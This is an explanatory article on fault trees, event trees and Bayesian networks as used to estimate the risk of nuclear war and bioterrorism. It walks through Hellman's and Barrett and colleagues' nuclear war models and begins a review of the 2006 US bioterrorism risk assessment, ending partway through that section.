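# Fault-tree and Bayesian network models of nuclear war and pandemics, and what they teach about modelling AI catastrophe

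## What are fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a way of estimating the chance of an accident for which there are few or no records. The analyst splits the accident into steps, gives each step a probability and combines the probabilities. Engineers developed the method for missiles, spacecraft and nuclear reactors, where the failures that worried them most had not yet happened. Since the 2000s, researchers of global catastrophic risk and some government analysts have applied it to nuclear war, bioterrorism and pandemics. More recently, others have applied it to the ways artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe.

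The models are usually drawn as diagrams. A fault tree runs back from an unwanted outcome to its causes. An event tree runs forward from a starting event through branching outcomes. A Bayesian network is a set of variables with arrows between them, in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. Most models of war and disease are fault trees or event trees, and few are full Bayesian networks. The arithmetic is short, and many disputes over the models are about one of its steps.

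### Fault trees

The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a training text for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, begins with the top event, the unwanted outcome at the head of the tree. If the top event is too general, the analysis becomes unmanageable, and if it is too specific, the analyst learns little about the system. Its examples of top events range from the loss of a submerged submarine to a car that does not start.

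The analyst writes the causes of the top event below it and joins them with gates. An OR gate means the event above occurs if at least one of the events below occurs. For example, a valve may be stuck closed because the hardware failed, somebody forgot to open it, or a test left it shut. An AND gate means the event above occurs only if all the events below occur. For example, a plant with two diesel generators and a battery loses its own direct-current supply only when all three are out of action. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way until reaching events for which there are data, or at least a defensible guess.

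The analyst assigns probabilities to the events at the bottom of the tree and calculates upward. Suppose first that the inputs to a gate are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the chance of another. For an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the input probabilities. If one component is down 1% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, both are down together 0.001% of the time. For an OR gate with two inputs of probability p and q, the exact answer is p + q − pq, since adding p and q counts twice the cases in which both occur. When the probabilities are small, pq hardly matters and engineers simply add p and q. This always overestimates the result, but Vesely and colleagues put the error at about 10% or less as long as the total stays below 0.1.

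Even before adding any numbers, an analyst can use the tree's gates to list the smallest combinations of faults that cause the top event, called minimal cut sets. If a cut set has only one member, that fault alone can cause the top event. For the numbers, the handbook asks only for the right order of magnitude and says that extreme precision "is not required (and is not believed!)". It also warns that a tree includes only the faults its analyst finds credible, so a cause nobody thought of adds nothing to the calculated probability of the top event.

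### Event trees and the Reactor Safety Study

The method in the handbook had already been tried on a large scale, after two failures. According to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history published by the Commission, the statistics director at General Electric's plutonium works at Hanford proposed in 1953 to treat a reactor disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. Staff would estimate each link separately and then combine the results. Within eight months the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and neither the statisticians nor the engineers understood both the reactors and the statistics.

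In the mid-1960s a contractor made another attempt for the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US regulator, and estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. Officials thought these figures impossibly optimistic and traced the error to common-cause accidents, in which several parts fail for the same reason. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that both break down because the same people maintained them badly. Multiplying the two failure probabilities together underestimates the chance that both pumps fail, because it treats the failures as independent.

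The builders of the Minuteman missile used fault trees before the nuclear industry borrowed them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, took sixty people three years and cost about four million dollars. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call it the first large-scale application of fault trees and event trees to catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. About fifty commercial plants were running in the United States at the time, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity in an accident, so Rasmussen's team could not measure the risk directly and had to estimate it.

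The team used the two diagrams together. An event tree began with something going wrong, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and branched at each safety system in turn, such as the emergency cooling or the containment building, depending on whether it worked or failed. Each route through the branches was one possible accident, and the team defined thousands of them. The team used fault trees to calculate the probabilities at the branch points. By combining figures for the failure of pumps, pipes and valves with figures for mistakes by operators and maintenance crews, it could work out how often a whole safety system would fail, even where nobody had data on such a failure.

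The event tree was adapted from the decision trees that business analysts used to choose under uncertainty. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, the new name was more apt because reactor safety systems are largely automatic and an accident involves few decisions. Wars and terrorist attacks involve many decisions, which analysts can include by drawing an influence diagram, a Bayesian network with decisions and their values added.

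The study's main estimate was that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. For the hundred reactors that the country expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. The study was heavily criticised, and the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in 1979, but the method remained in use.

### Conditional probabilities and annual rates

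The probabilities along a route through an event tree are conditional. Each is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have already happened, and the rule for combining them is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The rule holds whether or not A and B are independent. They are independent if B has the same probability given A as it does by itself, and an analyst who assumes this is making an empirical claim.

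Suppose, using invented figures, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, that the emergency cooling fails in 1 out of 100 such breaks, and that the containment fails in 1 out of 10 cases in which the first two things have happened. Multiplying these figures gives one release in a million years. The first figure is an annual rate, meaning the average number of such events expected in a year, and the other two are probabilities. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) carefully distinguishes the two. A probability concerns a single event and lies between 0 and 1, while a rate concerns a type of event and can be any number from zero upwards. Multiplying a rate by conditional probabilities gives another rate, which is why so many of these models end in a figure "per year".

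To turn a rate into a probability, cut the period into a great many short slices. If events come at a constant rate and one event does not make another more or less likely, the chance of an event in any slice is the rate multiplied by the length of the slice. The chance of getting through the whole period with no event is the product of the chances of getting through each slice, and as the slices shrink this product approaches exp(−rate × time), where exp is the exponential function. The probability of at least one event is what remains:

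P(at least one event) = 1 − exp(−rate × time).

At a rate of 0.1 a year, this gives 9.5% for one year and 63.2% for a decade. The expected number of events in a decade is one, but some decades will have two or three and others none, so the chance of at least one is well below 100%. When the rate is low, the annual probability is almost equal to it. A rate of 0.01 a year gives an annual probability of 0.995%, so many writers say "annual probability" when they strictly mean a rate. The difference grows over long periods. The reactor study's figure of one in 200 a year, held constant, gives 22% over fifty years, whereas multiplying it by fifty would give 25%.

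The condition that the rate be constant is easy to overlook. The rate of nuclear war was higher during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 than in an ordinary month. An average over calm and tense years may still be useful for estimating the risk over a long period, but it is a poor guide to the risk next week.

### Two safeguards and a crisis

Baum and colleagues point out that international tension raises several inputs to a nuclear war model at once. Wars and crises break out more often, some kinds of false alarm become more common, and leaders are more likely to believe alarms and act on them.

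Suppose either of two safeguards, A and B, is enough to stop an accident, and each fails 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

Now suppose there is a crisis 10% of the time, and each safeguard fails 55% of the time in a crisis and 5% of the time in a calm period. Within either kind of period, the two safeguards still fail independently.

| Condition | Share of the time | Each safeguard fails | Both fail | Contribution to joint failure |
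|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.225% |
| Crisis | 10% | 55% | 30.25% | 3.025% |
| Overall | 100% | 10% | | 3.25% |

Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, since 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. An engineer who tested either one alone, even for years, would see nothing wrong. Yet the two fail together 3.25% of the time, more than three times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and over nine-tenths of these joint failures happen during crises.

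Adding safeguards helps less than it seems to. A third safeguard of the same kind would cut the joint failure rate from 1% to 0.1% if all three were independent, but with the crisis in the model it only cuts the rate from 3.25% to about 1.7%. At an OR gate, the shared cause lowers the chance of failure instead. The chance that at least one of two safeguards fails is 19% if they are independent and 16.75% with the shared cause, because the failures tend to happen together. So assuming independence is mainly a problem at AND gates, where a designer has put the backups.

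Over time the gap becomes large. Suppose the safeguards are needed once every two years on average, at the same rate in calm and crisis. If they fail independently, accidents occur at a rate of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year, and the formula gives a 22% chance of at least one in fifty years. Including the crisis raises the average rate to 0.01625 a year and the chance to about 56%. If the safeguards are needed mostly during crises, the chance is higher still, because in a crisis both fail together 30% of the time.

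Vesely and colleagues tell analysts to write a dependent event as "B given A". They warn that when every route to the top event needs two or more failures, assuming independence may make the calculated probability far too low. They consider such a figure useful for comparing designs but not for estimating absolute risk.

### Rewriting a fault tree as a Bayesian network

The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised Bayesian networks as a language for reasoning with probabilities. Portinale and Bobbio (2013) regard the assumption of independence as the major weakness of fault trees. Their *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* shows that a fixed procedure can turn a fault tree into a Bayesian network.

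1. Make each basic event at the foot of the tree into a variable with no arrows pointing to it, and give it the probability it had in the tree. If the same component appears in several places in the tree, it becomes one variable in the network.
2. Make each gate into a variable, with arrows running to it from its inputs.
3. Give each of these a table with a row for every combination of inputs. For an AND gate the table holds a 1 where all the inputs have occurred and a 0 in every other row. For an OR gate it holds a 0 where none has occurred and a 1 everywhere else.

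At this stage the network gives the same answers as the tree, but the modeller can now change it to get better ones. In the example above, the modeller adds a variable for the crisis and draws an arrow from it to each safeguard. The table for the crisis has one entry, 10%. The table for each safeguard has two, 55% with a crisis and 5% without. The AND gate is unchanged, and the top event now has a probability of 3.25%.

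The table can also contain probabilities between 0 and 1. Portinale and Bobbio study an industrial controller with two power supplies, and imagine a spare, shared with other machines, that is free 30% of the time when both supplies are down. The probability of failure when both are down then drops from 1 to 0.7. Variables can have more than two states, so a modeller could add "tense" between "calm" and "crisis".

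A Bayesian network also lets us use evidence about any variable to update the others. A fault tree calculation normally goes up, from causes to the top event. In a network, we can set any variable to its observed value and recompute the rest with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose safeguard A has just failed. There is a crisis and A fails 5.5% of the time, and there is calm and A fails 4.5% of the time, so the probability of a crisis rises from 10% to 55%. The probability that B will also fail rises from 10% to 32.5%, although there is no arrow between A and B. If both have failed, the probability of a crisis is 93%.

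Portinale and Bobbio do the same with their controller, which sends a signal through three parallel channels and takes the majority result. After 400,000 hours of operation, each central processor has a 17.5% chance of having failed, and the whole system has a 22% chance. Learning that the system has failed raises the chance for each processor to 38.4%. It also makes an output unit more likely to be broken than an input unit (20.4% against 17.2%), because the design has more backup on the input side. Without that information, the output unit is slightly less likely to be broken (9.3% against 10.6%).

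A fault tree can also give 3.25% if the analyst draws separate branches for calm and crisis. Baum and colleagues describe a fault tree that does this for inadvertent nuclear war (war begun by a state that wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack). But the branches multiply with each additional shared cause, and a network represents the same causes more compactly. The network's probability tables can still grow large. A two-state variable with arrows from three other two-state variables needs eight probabilities, and one with arrows from ten needs 1,024, unless the modeller assumes a simpler pattern such as a gate. Most of the entries are zeros and ones for a controller, but for a war or an epidemic somebody has to estimate them. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts among the method's main limits, along with the burden of computation.

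### Uncertain inputs

So far every input has been a single figure, such as a crisis raising the failure rate to 55%. In practice, a specialist might say only that the rate is somewhere between 30% and 80%. Analysts usually use Monte Carlo sampling to carry such ranges through to the result. A computer draws a value for each uncertain input from its range, calculates the model's result, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution, and the analyst reports its average and perhaps the range that holds the middle 90% of them.

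Suppose the share of time in crisis is anywhere from 5% to 20% and the failure rate in a crisis is anywhere from 30% to 80%, with all values in each range equally likely, while the failure rate in calm stays at 5%. The safeguards then fail together 0.7% of the time if both inputs are at their lowest, and 13% if both are at their highest. Random sampling gives an average of about 4.3%, with 90% of trials between roughly 1.2% and 9.4%. Extreme results are rare because both inputs have to be near the same end of their ranges in the same trial.

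That result contains two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance, which statisticians call aleatory uncertainty. Even somebody who knew that the safeguards fail together 3.25% of the time could not say whether they would fail on the next occasion. The second is ignorance of the true percentage, called epistemic uncertainty, and it accounts for the spread from 1.2% to 9.4%. Baum and colleagues call a range of probabilities "uncertainty about uncertainty" and suggest reading it as a statement about frequencies, which here means that the safeguards fail together at some unknown rate between 1.2% and 9.4%.

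The distinction between ignorance and chance helps in deciding what to study, because research can reduce ignorance but not chance. Vesely and colleagues suggest trying a high and a low value for one input at a time. If the top event's probability barely changes, the analyst can leave that input alone, but if it changes a good deal, the input deserves better data or a more detailed branch.

The procedure has changed little since. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each input, fit a distribution to the answers and run Monte Carlo simulations. The simulations account for both the experts' uncertainty about the inputs and the natural variation in outcomes. When a single final curve combines the two, readers need to know how much of its width comes from each.

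Sampling varies only the numbers already in the model, so a wide range of results does not protect against a missing branch. It can also reintroduce the error of assuming independence, this time between failure rates. Suppose the two safeguards fail independently but share a design, and the analyst thinks that design's failure rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, an average of 10%. If the computer draws a separate rate for each safeguard, the average chance of joint failure is 1%. But both safeguards have the same rate, so the computer should draw once and use the value for both, which gives 1.25%. If the two possible rates are 1% and 19%, the correct figure is 1.81%.

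## How do models of nuclear war work, and what numbers do they give?

In 2008 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, searched for studies of how often nuclear deterrence fails and found none, though a few existed. Ten years later, Baum and colleagues found nine works that modelled or estimated the probability of nuclear war, including Hellman's and two by members of their own team. Early Cold War strategists had used game theory to ask when a state might have an incentive to strike first, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). Identifying such incentives does not give the rate at which deterrence fails. Hellman estimated that rate by breaking nuclear war into a chain of four steps.

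### A crisis over Cuba

The chain has only one trigger, a crisis over Cuba. Something happens that could cause a crisis, the crisis breaks out, one side uses a nuclear weapon, and the exchange grows into a full-scale war between the United States and Russia.

The figures for the first two steps come from history. In a student handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2012) counts three potential initiating events in fifty years, or 0.06 a year. They are the American deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Only the first led to a crisis over Cuba, so Hellman puts the chance that an initiating event leads to a crisis at one in three, which gives 0.02 crises a year.

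The number of initiating events matters less than it seems to, because it cancels out when the two inputs are multiplied, leaving one Cuban missile crisis in fifty years. If a historian found a fourth event that did not lead to a crisis, the rate of initiating events would rise to 0.08 a year, but the chance of one leading to a crisis would fall to one in four, so the product would still be 0.02.

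The third step has no such record, so Hellman turned to the opinions of people who had taken part in the 1962 crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put them at about 1%, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman used a range of 10% to 50%. He discounted Bundy's and Dillon's views because the Americans did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and had given little thought to whether Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons, which they did. He used the same range for the fourth step, for which he had even less evidence.

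- Lowest: 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0002 a year
- Highest: 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.005 a year

That is one full-scale war in 5,000 years at the low end and one in 200 years at the high end. Over a 78-year lifetime, the risk is between 1.5% and about one in three. Hellman regards this as a lower bound, since wars can start in places other than Cuba.

The true uncertainty is wider than the range suggests. Baum and colleagues argue that the first two inputs should also have had ranges, because three events are a tiny sample and the future may not resemble the past. Hellman accepts in the handout that one could argue for a crisis rate of 1% or 4% a year, but thinks this would not change the conclusion much. Those rates would widen the result to between 0.01% and 1% a year. Using Bundy's 1% as the low end of the third step would lower the original minimum to 0.002%. If Kennedy's odds were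 for full-scale war, however, the third step already includes the fourth, and the result rises to between 0.2% and 1% a year.

Hellman (2021), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, replaces the chain with a shorter argument that the risk of nuclear war is on the order of 1% a year. Hellman argues that 10% is too high because there had been no nuclear war in 66 years of nuclear deterrence, counting from 1955. He argues that 0.1% is too low because it would mean current policies could continue for about a thousand years before war became a serious prospect. At one major crisis every 66 years, that period would include about fifteen crises, and Hellman thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

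The upper limit is well supported, since if the risk were 10% a year, the chance of 66 years without nuclear war would be about one in a thousand. The lower limit depends on the disagreement among Kennedy's advisers. If each crisis has a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, there is a 79% chance that at least one of fifteen crises will. With Bundy's estimate of 1% per crisis, the chance is 14%.

In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the risk of nuclear war before Russia invaded Ukraine to playing a round of Russian roulette every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing a round every year. If the gun has six chambers, those are rates of about 1% and 17% a year.

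### From a warning to a launch

Hellman's chain starts with a political quarrel and leaves out what happens in the warning centres. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler start with those centres in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013). The top event of their fault tree is a launch by the United States or Russia in response to a mistaken warning of attack. They follow the warning through three levels of conference at NORAD, the command that watches for missiles approaching North America, and assume that the Russian system works roughly the same way.

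| Conference | When it takes place | US frequency, 1977–1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | One sensor system gives a sign of attack | 43 to 255 a year |
| Threat Assessment Conference | A second sensor system agrees | None in four of the years, two in each of the other three |
| Missile Attack Conference | NORAD has high confidence in the warning, and the President must decide whether to launch | None known |

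In calm periods, an inadvertent war needs three things, which the tree joins with an AND gate: a false alarm that reaches the second level, its promotion to the third, and a decision to launch. A separate branch for crises has the same three inputs with different probabilities. It also adds a source of alarms, because in a crisis a first-level alarm can count as serious if staff have not explained it by the time leaders must decide.

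The extra source arises from how NORAD weighed its evidence. Barrett and colleagues quote the analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence already points towards an attack, so one faulty sensor is enough to produce high confidence. The crisis is therefore a shared cause that can make otherwise independent safeguards fail together.

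Whether staff explain an alarm in time depends on how long they have. Barrett and colleagues assume that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, so that

P(still unexplained) = exp(−decision time ÷ average resolution time).

In the model, alarms most likely take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives the decision times. In a crisis, Russian leaders who receive signs of an attack by land-based missiles most likely have about 16 minutes to decide, and under the formula only 1% of alarms are still unresolved by then. American leaders who receive signs of a launch from a nearby submarine have about 3 minutes, which leaves 40% unresolved. Russian leaders in the same position have effectively no time, so almost every alarm is unresolved when they must decide.

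Barrett and colleagues take the rate of crises from Hellman. They let it vary between zero and 0.06 a year, with 0.02 most likely. They let each crisis last between 13 and 30 days, based on two ways of measuring the length of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. On average, the two countries are then in crisis about 0.16% of the time, or 14 hours a year.

No leader has ever launched missiles on a false alarm, so there is no frequency to use for the last step. Barrett and colleagues begin by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the occasions when a launch could have happened and did not. If there were n such occasions, the density for the probability p becomes

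f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)^n,

and its average is 1/(n + 2). For calm periods they count one occasion. In 1995 Russian radar picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine, and Russian leaders considered a response and decided against it. With n = 1, the average chance of a launch is one in three. For crises they count no occasions, so the average is one in two.

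These figures are very high, and they reflect a lack of data more than any evidence about leaders. Barrett and colleagues say that the method is better at giving a range than a best estimate, and that its shortcomings may be most obvious at this step.

### What the fault tree gives

Barrett and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of inputs for each of two versions of the model. In the main version, "Danger Calm", a false alarm can lead to a launch at any time. In the other, "Safe Calm", leaders believe an alarm only during a crisis. The table gives the annual probability of inadvertent war.

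| | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Middle 90% of results | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |
| Median if one country moves its submarines away | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Median if both do | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Median if one country lowers its alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Median if both do | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The mean is about twice the median because a minority of samples combine several high inputs. The range is wide enough to support very different views of the danger. At a constant rate over fifty years, the chance of inadvertent war would be 1% at the lower end of the range and 97% at the upper end.

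About half of the average risk in the main version comes from crises, although they take up only 14 hours of an average year. Dividing the Safe Calm mean by the average crisis rate of about 0.027 a year gives roughly one inadvertent launch for every two or three crises. That is close to Kennedy's odds, but it depends heavily on the assumption that leaders in a crisis launch half the time.

Moving submarines away from the other country's coast lengthens the flight of their missiles, which gives that country's staff more time to work out what caused an alarm. The median estimate of the risk falls by two-thirds if both countries do this, and by nearly half if only one does. The other side would have to believe that the submarines had moved, and Barrett and colleagues note that a country could exploit that belief to launch a surprise attack from close by.

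The figures for lower alert levels are less informative because they are based on the assumption that a false alarm cannot lead to a launch while forces are on lowered alert. If both countries lower their alert half the time, the risk therefore halves by definition. The proposal also requires that neither side can tell when the other's forces are off alert.

One branch of the tree covers nuclear terrorism that a government mistakes for an attack by the other state. Its rate is based on a survey of security specialists. In the main version, this branch adds a median of 0.0006 third-level warnings a year, compared with 0.01 from ordinary false alarms. That comparison assumes that a terrorist attack is as likely during a crisis as at any other time.

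### How much the quiet years prove

Barrett and colleagues checked their result against the historical record. They assume that the warning systems and procedures in their model had been in place since 1975, and there was no inadvertent war in the 37 years to 2012. If the annual probability of such a war is u, the chance of 37 years without one is (1 − u)^37. That chance is below 5% when u is above about 0.08, so the record is evidence against any model with a best estimate higher than that. Their best estimate is 0.02, which is below this threshold.

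This test is easy to pass, since the chance of 37 quiet years is 47% with their mean, 72% with their median and 99% at the bottom of their range. They expect many readers to find even 8% a year too high to be a useful limit. Baum and colleagues argue that the record deserves even less trust because few people would be around to study the question after a very large nuclear war. Anyone who does study it is therefore likely to look back on a history without one.

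As a second check, Barrett and colleagues compare their median with Hellman's estimate of around 1% a year. The agreement is only weak support for their median, because they took their crisis rate from Hellman and because his estimate is meant to cover every cause of a war between the two countries, while theirs covers only false alarms.

The alarm data are also old. NORAD stopped releasing its false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s, so Barrett and colleagues had to assume that the rates from 1977 to 1983 still applied. They ran the model with lower alarm rates to see how much this assumption mattered, and the risk of war fell by less than the number of alarms did.

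The cause is the formula for events that have never occurred, which the authors also use for the chance that a second-level alarm is promoted to the third level. Take a simplified case with two second-level alarms a year for 37 years and no promotions. Here n is 74, the average chance of promotion is 1 in 76, and the expected rate of promotions is 2/76, or about 0.026 a year. With one alarm a year, n is 37, the chance of promotion is 1 in 39, and the rate is again about 0.026. Halving the number of alarms nearly doubles the estimated chance of promotion, so the rate barely changes. The full model includes other kinds of alarm, so the offset there is only partial.

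This is partly reasonable, because if staff have dealt with few alarms, we have less evidence that they are good at dismissing false ones. But it makes the model bad at estimating the value of better sensors, since a new radar that gives fewer false alarms does not make officers more likely to believe the ones that remain.

### More routes to war

False alarms in the warning system are only one way an inadvertent war could begin. In *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a RAND Corporation paper, Barrett (2016) draws three fault trees but assigns them no probabilities. The first is close to the 2013 tree, but without the terrorism branch.

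The second covers a conventional war near Russia's borders in which American forces cross a Russian threshold for using nuclear weapons. They may misjudge the effect of a deliberate action, such as an air strike on command posts, or cross the threshold by accident, for example by bombing the wrong target. Russia responds with a short-range nuclear weapon, and the war then escalates to long-range ones.

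The third tree concerns Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s to let its forces retaliate even if an attack killed the leadership. Analysts disagree about how far Moscow deployed it. By most accounts, leaders switch it on in a crisis, sensors monitor for a nuclear explosion, and an officer in a bunker makes the final decision with very little information. A false alarm would require something resembling a nuclear explosion, such as a large meteorite, and in some versions a loss of communications at about the same time.

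Barrett's discussion shows that adding up separate fault trees can mislead, because a change that raises the risk in one tree can lower it in another, and separate trees do not show the connection. Dead Hand creates a new route to war but may make the first route less likely, since leaders who trust it to retaliate for them have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Barrett also lists changes that would raise several inputs at once. For instance, by November 2015 Russia had only one working early-warning satellite, and events in Ukraine had made a conventional war more likely.

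Baum and colleagues tried to put every important route into one model. They define nuclear war as a nuclear attack by one state on another, and divide it according to what the attacker believes. Either a state knows that it is striking first, or it wrongly thinks that it is already under nuclear attack:

rate of nuclear war = (rate of threats × P(deliberate first strike)) + (rate of false beliefs × P(mistaken retaliation)).

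The first half has six scenarios, because a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting can each escalate intentionally or inadvertently. The second half has eight. Four begin with a real nuclear explosion that is not an act of war: an unauthorised detonation, a terrorist group's own bomb, an accident at home or an accident on foreign soil. The other four are false alarms caused by a military exercise, a non-military event such as a research rocket, human error or a technical fault.

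The authors then collected 60 historical incidents and sorted them into the fourteen scenarios. One incident is the Second World War, the only nuclear war so far. The list is more complete for conventional wars than for nuclear terrorism, and for the United States than for other countries, so the number of incidents in each scenario is only a rough guide to how often such incidents occur. Some incidents fit several scenarios. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, included intentional escalation, inadvertent escalation and false alarms.

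Baum and colleagues did not calculate a probability. The incidents give some idea of how often each scenario starts, but not of how often it would end in war. Estimating that requires someone to judge how close each incident came. They expected that any figures would need considerable guesswork and would probably be quite mistaken.

### How close were the near misses?

Historians disagree about how close past incidents came to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues contrast Lewis and colleagues (2014), who argue that many came quite close, with Tertrais (2017), who argues that none has since 1945. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* sets out both sides for the Cuban missile crisis. One side treats the mishaps during the crisis as close calls from which analysts can infer the risk that deterrence fails, and the other disputes that they were close calls.

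The best-known case is the Soviet submarine B-59. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make it surface, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow its launch. In other accounts, Arkhipov did calm Savitsky down, but the submarine was never close to firing.

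In a 2021 chapter, Hellman puts the chance that this encounter would have led to the use of the torpedo at around 25%, if the first account is right, because one of the two officers wanted to use it. He reasons similarly about the 1999 Kosovo crisis, when a British general refused an American superior's order that he feared would lead to combat with Russian troops. One of the two generals thought the risk worth taking, so Hellman suggests 50% as a first guess at the chance that someone in the British general's place would have obeyed. Two people are a very small sample, and anyone who accepts the other accounts of B-59 would put the chance of the torpedo being used close to zero.

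Analysts who agree on the facts can still draw opposite conclusions from them. Hellman treats a near miss as evidence that the danger was real, and so raises the estimate. In the model of Barrett and colleagues, the Norwegian rocket incident can lower it, because Russian leaders received a serious warning and did not launch. Counting that decision cuts the average chance of a launch after such a warning in calm periods from one in two to one in three. But the incident also shows that a false alarm can reach the top level. Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance of this with a formula for events that have never happened, and counting the rocket as one such event roughly doubles that chance. The incident can therefore raise or lower the final figure, depending on where the analyst enters it.

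### Forecasts since 2024

Some more recent estimates come from asking people directly how likely nuclear war is. Open Nuclear Network (2024) reports forecasts of the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, with a median of 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Spread evenly over about 21 years, these medians are roughly 0.24% and 0.05% a year.

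Both forecasts are within Hellman's 2008 range and well below the 0.9% median of Barrett and colleagues, even though they cover every cause and every pair of nuclear states. The experts spread the risk fairly evenly over five regional conflicts, with Russia and NATO only somewhat ahead. That would put the risk for Russia and NATO at little more than 0.05% a year, about a seventeenth of the fault tree's figure for false alarms alone. The forecasts may be too low, but we would also expect this gap if one in three and one in two are far too high as estimates of the chance that a leader launches on a false alarm.

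Other researchers have studied particular conflicts. Hu, Kamel and Story (2025), in *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, map how a conflict between the United States and China could turn nuclear before 2030. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) discusses how forecasts could help governments stop a conventional war from becoming nuclear, or a limited nuclear war from becoming all-out. Forecasts for a specific conflict can account for current events, unlike a rate based on 1962 and the alarm records of 1977 to 1983.

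## Why did reviewers reject the US bioterrorism risk assessment?

A model of nuclear war has to assign a probability to a leader's decision. The US government's first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, finished in 2006, similarly assigned thousands of probabilities to terrorists' decisions. In 2008, the reviewers the government had asked to check the assessment's methods advised against basing any decision on it until its faults were corrected.

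A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of biological threats to guide spending on defences. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) hired Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, to produce the first one. DHS then asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to form a committee to review it. The committee's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), criticised the assessment for mathematical mistakes, for models far more detailed than the data behind them, and for the way it represented terrorist behaviour.

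### Seventeen stages and 28 agents

The assessment was an event tree, a method its builders took from reactor safety. A Battelle engineer told the committee that adapting the method from nuclear accidents to terrorism was generally straightforward, according to slides that DHS (2008) later released. However, Battelle found no use for the fault trees that were part of the reactor method, and relied mainly on expert judgement for the branch probabilities.

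The tree had 17 stages, according to *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2008 report. The first stage was how often each type of group starts an attack. Later stages covered the choice of a target and a biological agent (a germ or toxin), the preparations, the attack and its detection. The attackers made a choice at 12 of the stages, and the authorities had a chance to stop the plot or detect the attack at the other five. Each outcome's probability could depend on what had happened at earlier stages.

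A single tree for all 28 agents would have been too large to handle, so Battelle solved the tree once for each agent and combined the results using the probability that attackers would choose that agent. One agent's tree could in theory have about 350 million paths, counting ten levels of harm at the end. Many paths stopped early because the attackers failed or the authorities caught them, and the assessment reported between 1,184 and 192,928 scenarios per agent. Battelle's slides, which apparently count differently, give more than 35 million scenarios for anthrax alone. In about 870,000 of those, the attack goes ahead and the probability is above zero.

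Experts, most of them Battelle's own staff, supplied a range for each branch probability. These ranges became more than 3,000 distributions, and a computer drew 500 complete sets of values from them. Separate simulations estimated the deaths.

The probability that attackers would choose a given agent came from two sources. Intelligence analysts ranked the agents roughly, mainly by familiarity, and Battelle scored them on their characteristics. Battelle then combined the two:

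probability of choice ∝ (analysts' ranking)^0.6 × (characteristics score)^0.4.

Alan Washburn, an operations researcher whom the committee asked for an outside opinion, argued in *Review of BTRA Modeling* (2008) that the formula in this step may count an agent's lethality twice. An expert who already knows how lethal an agent is will probably have allowed for that in the ranking. Washburn also doubted that the experts all understood the question in the same way. This step considerably affects the final ranking, because three of the 28 agents together had about an 80% chance of being the attackers' choice.

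### A ranking without a scale

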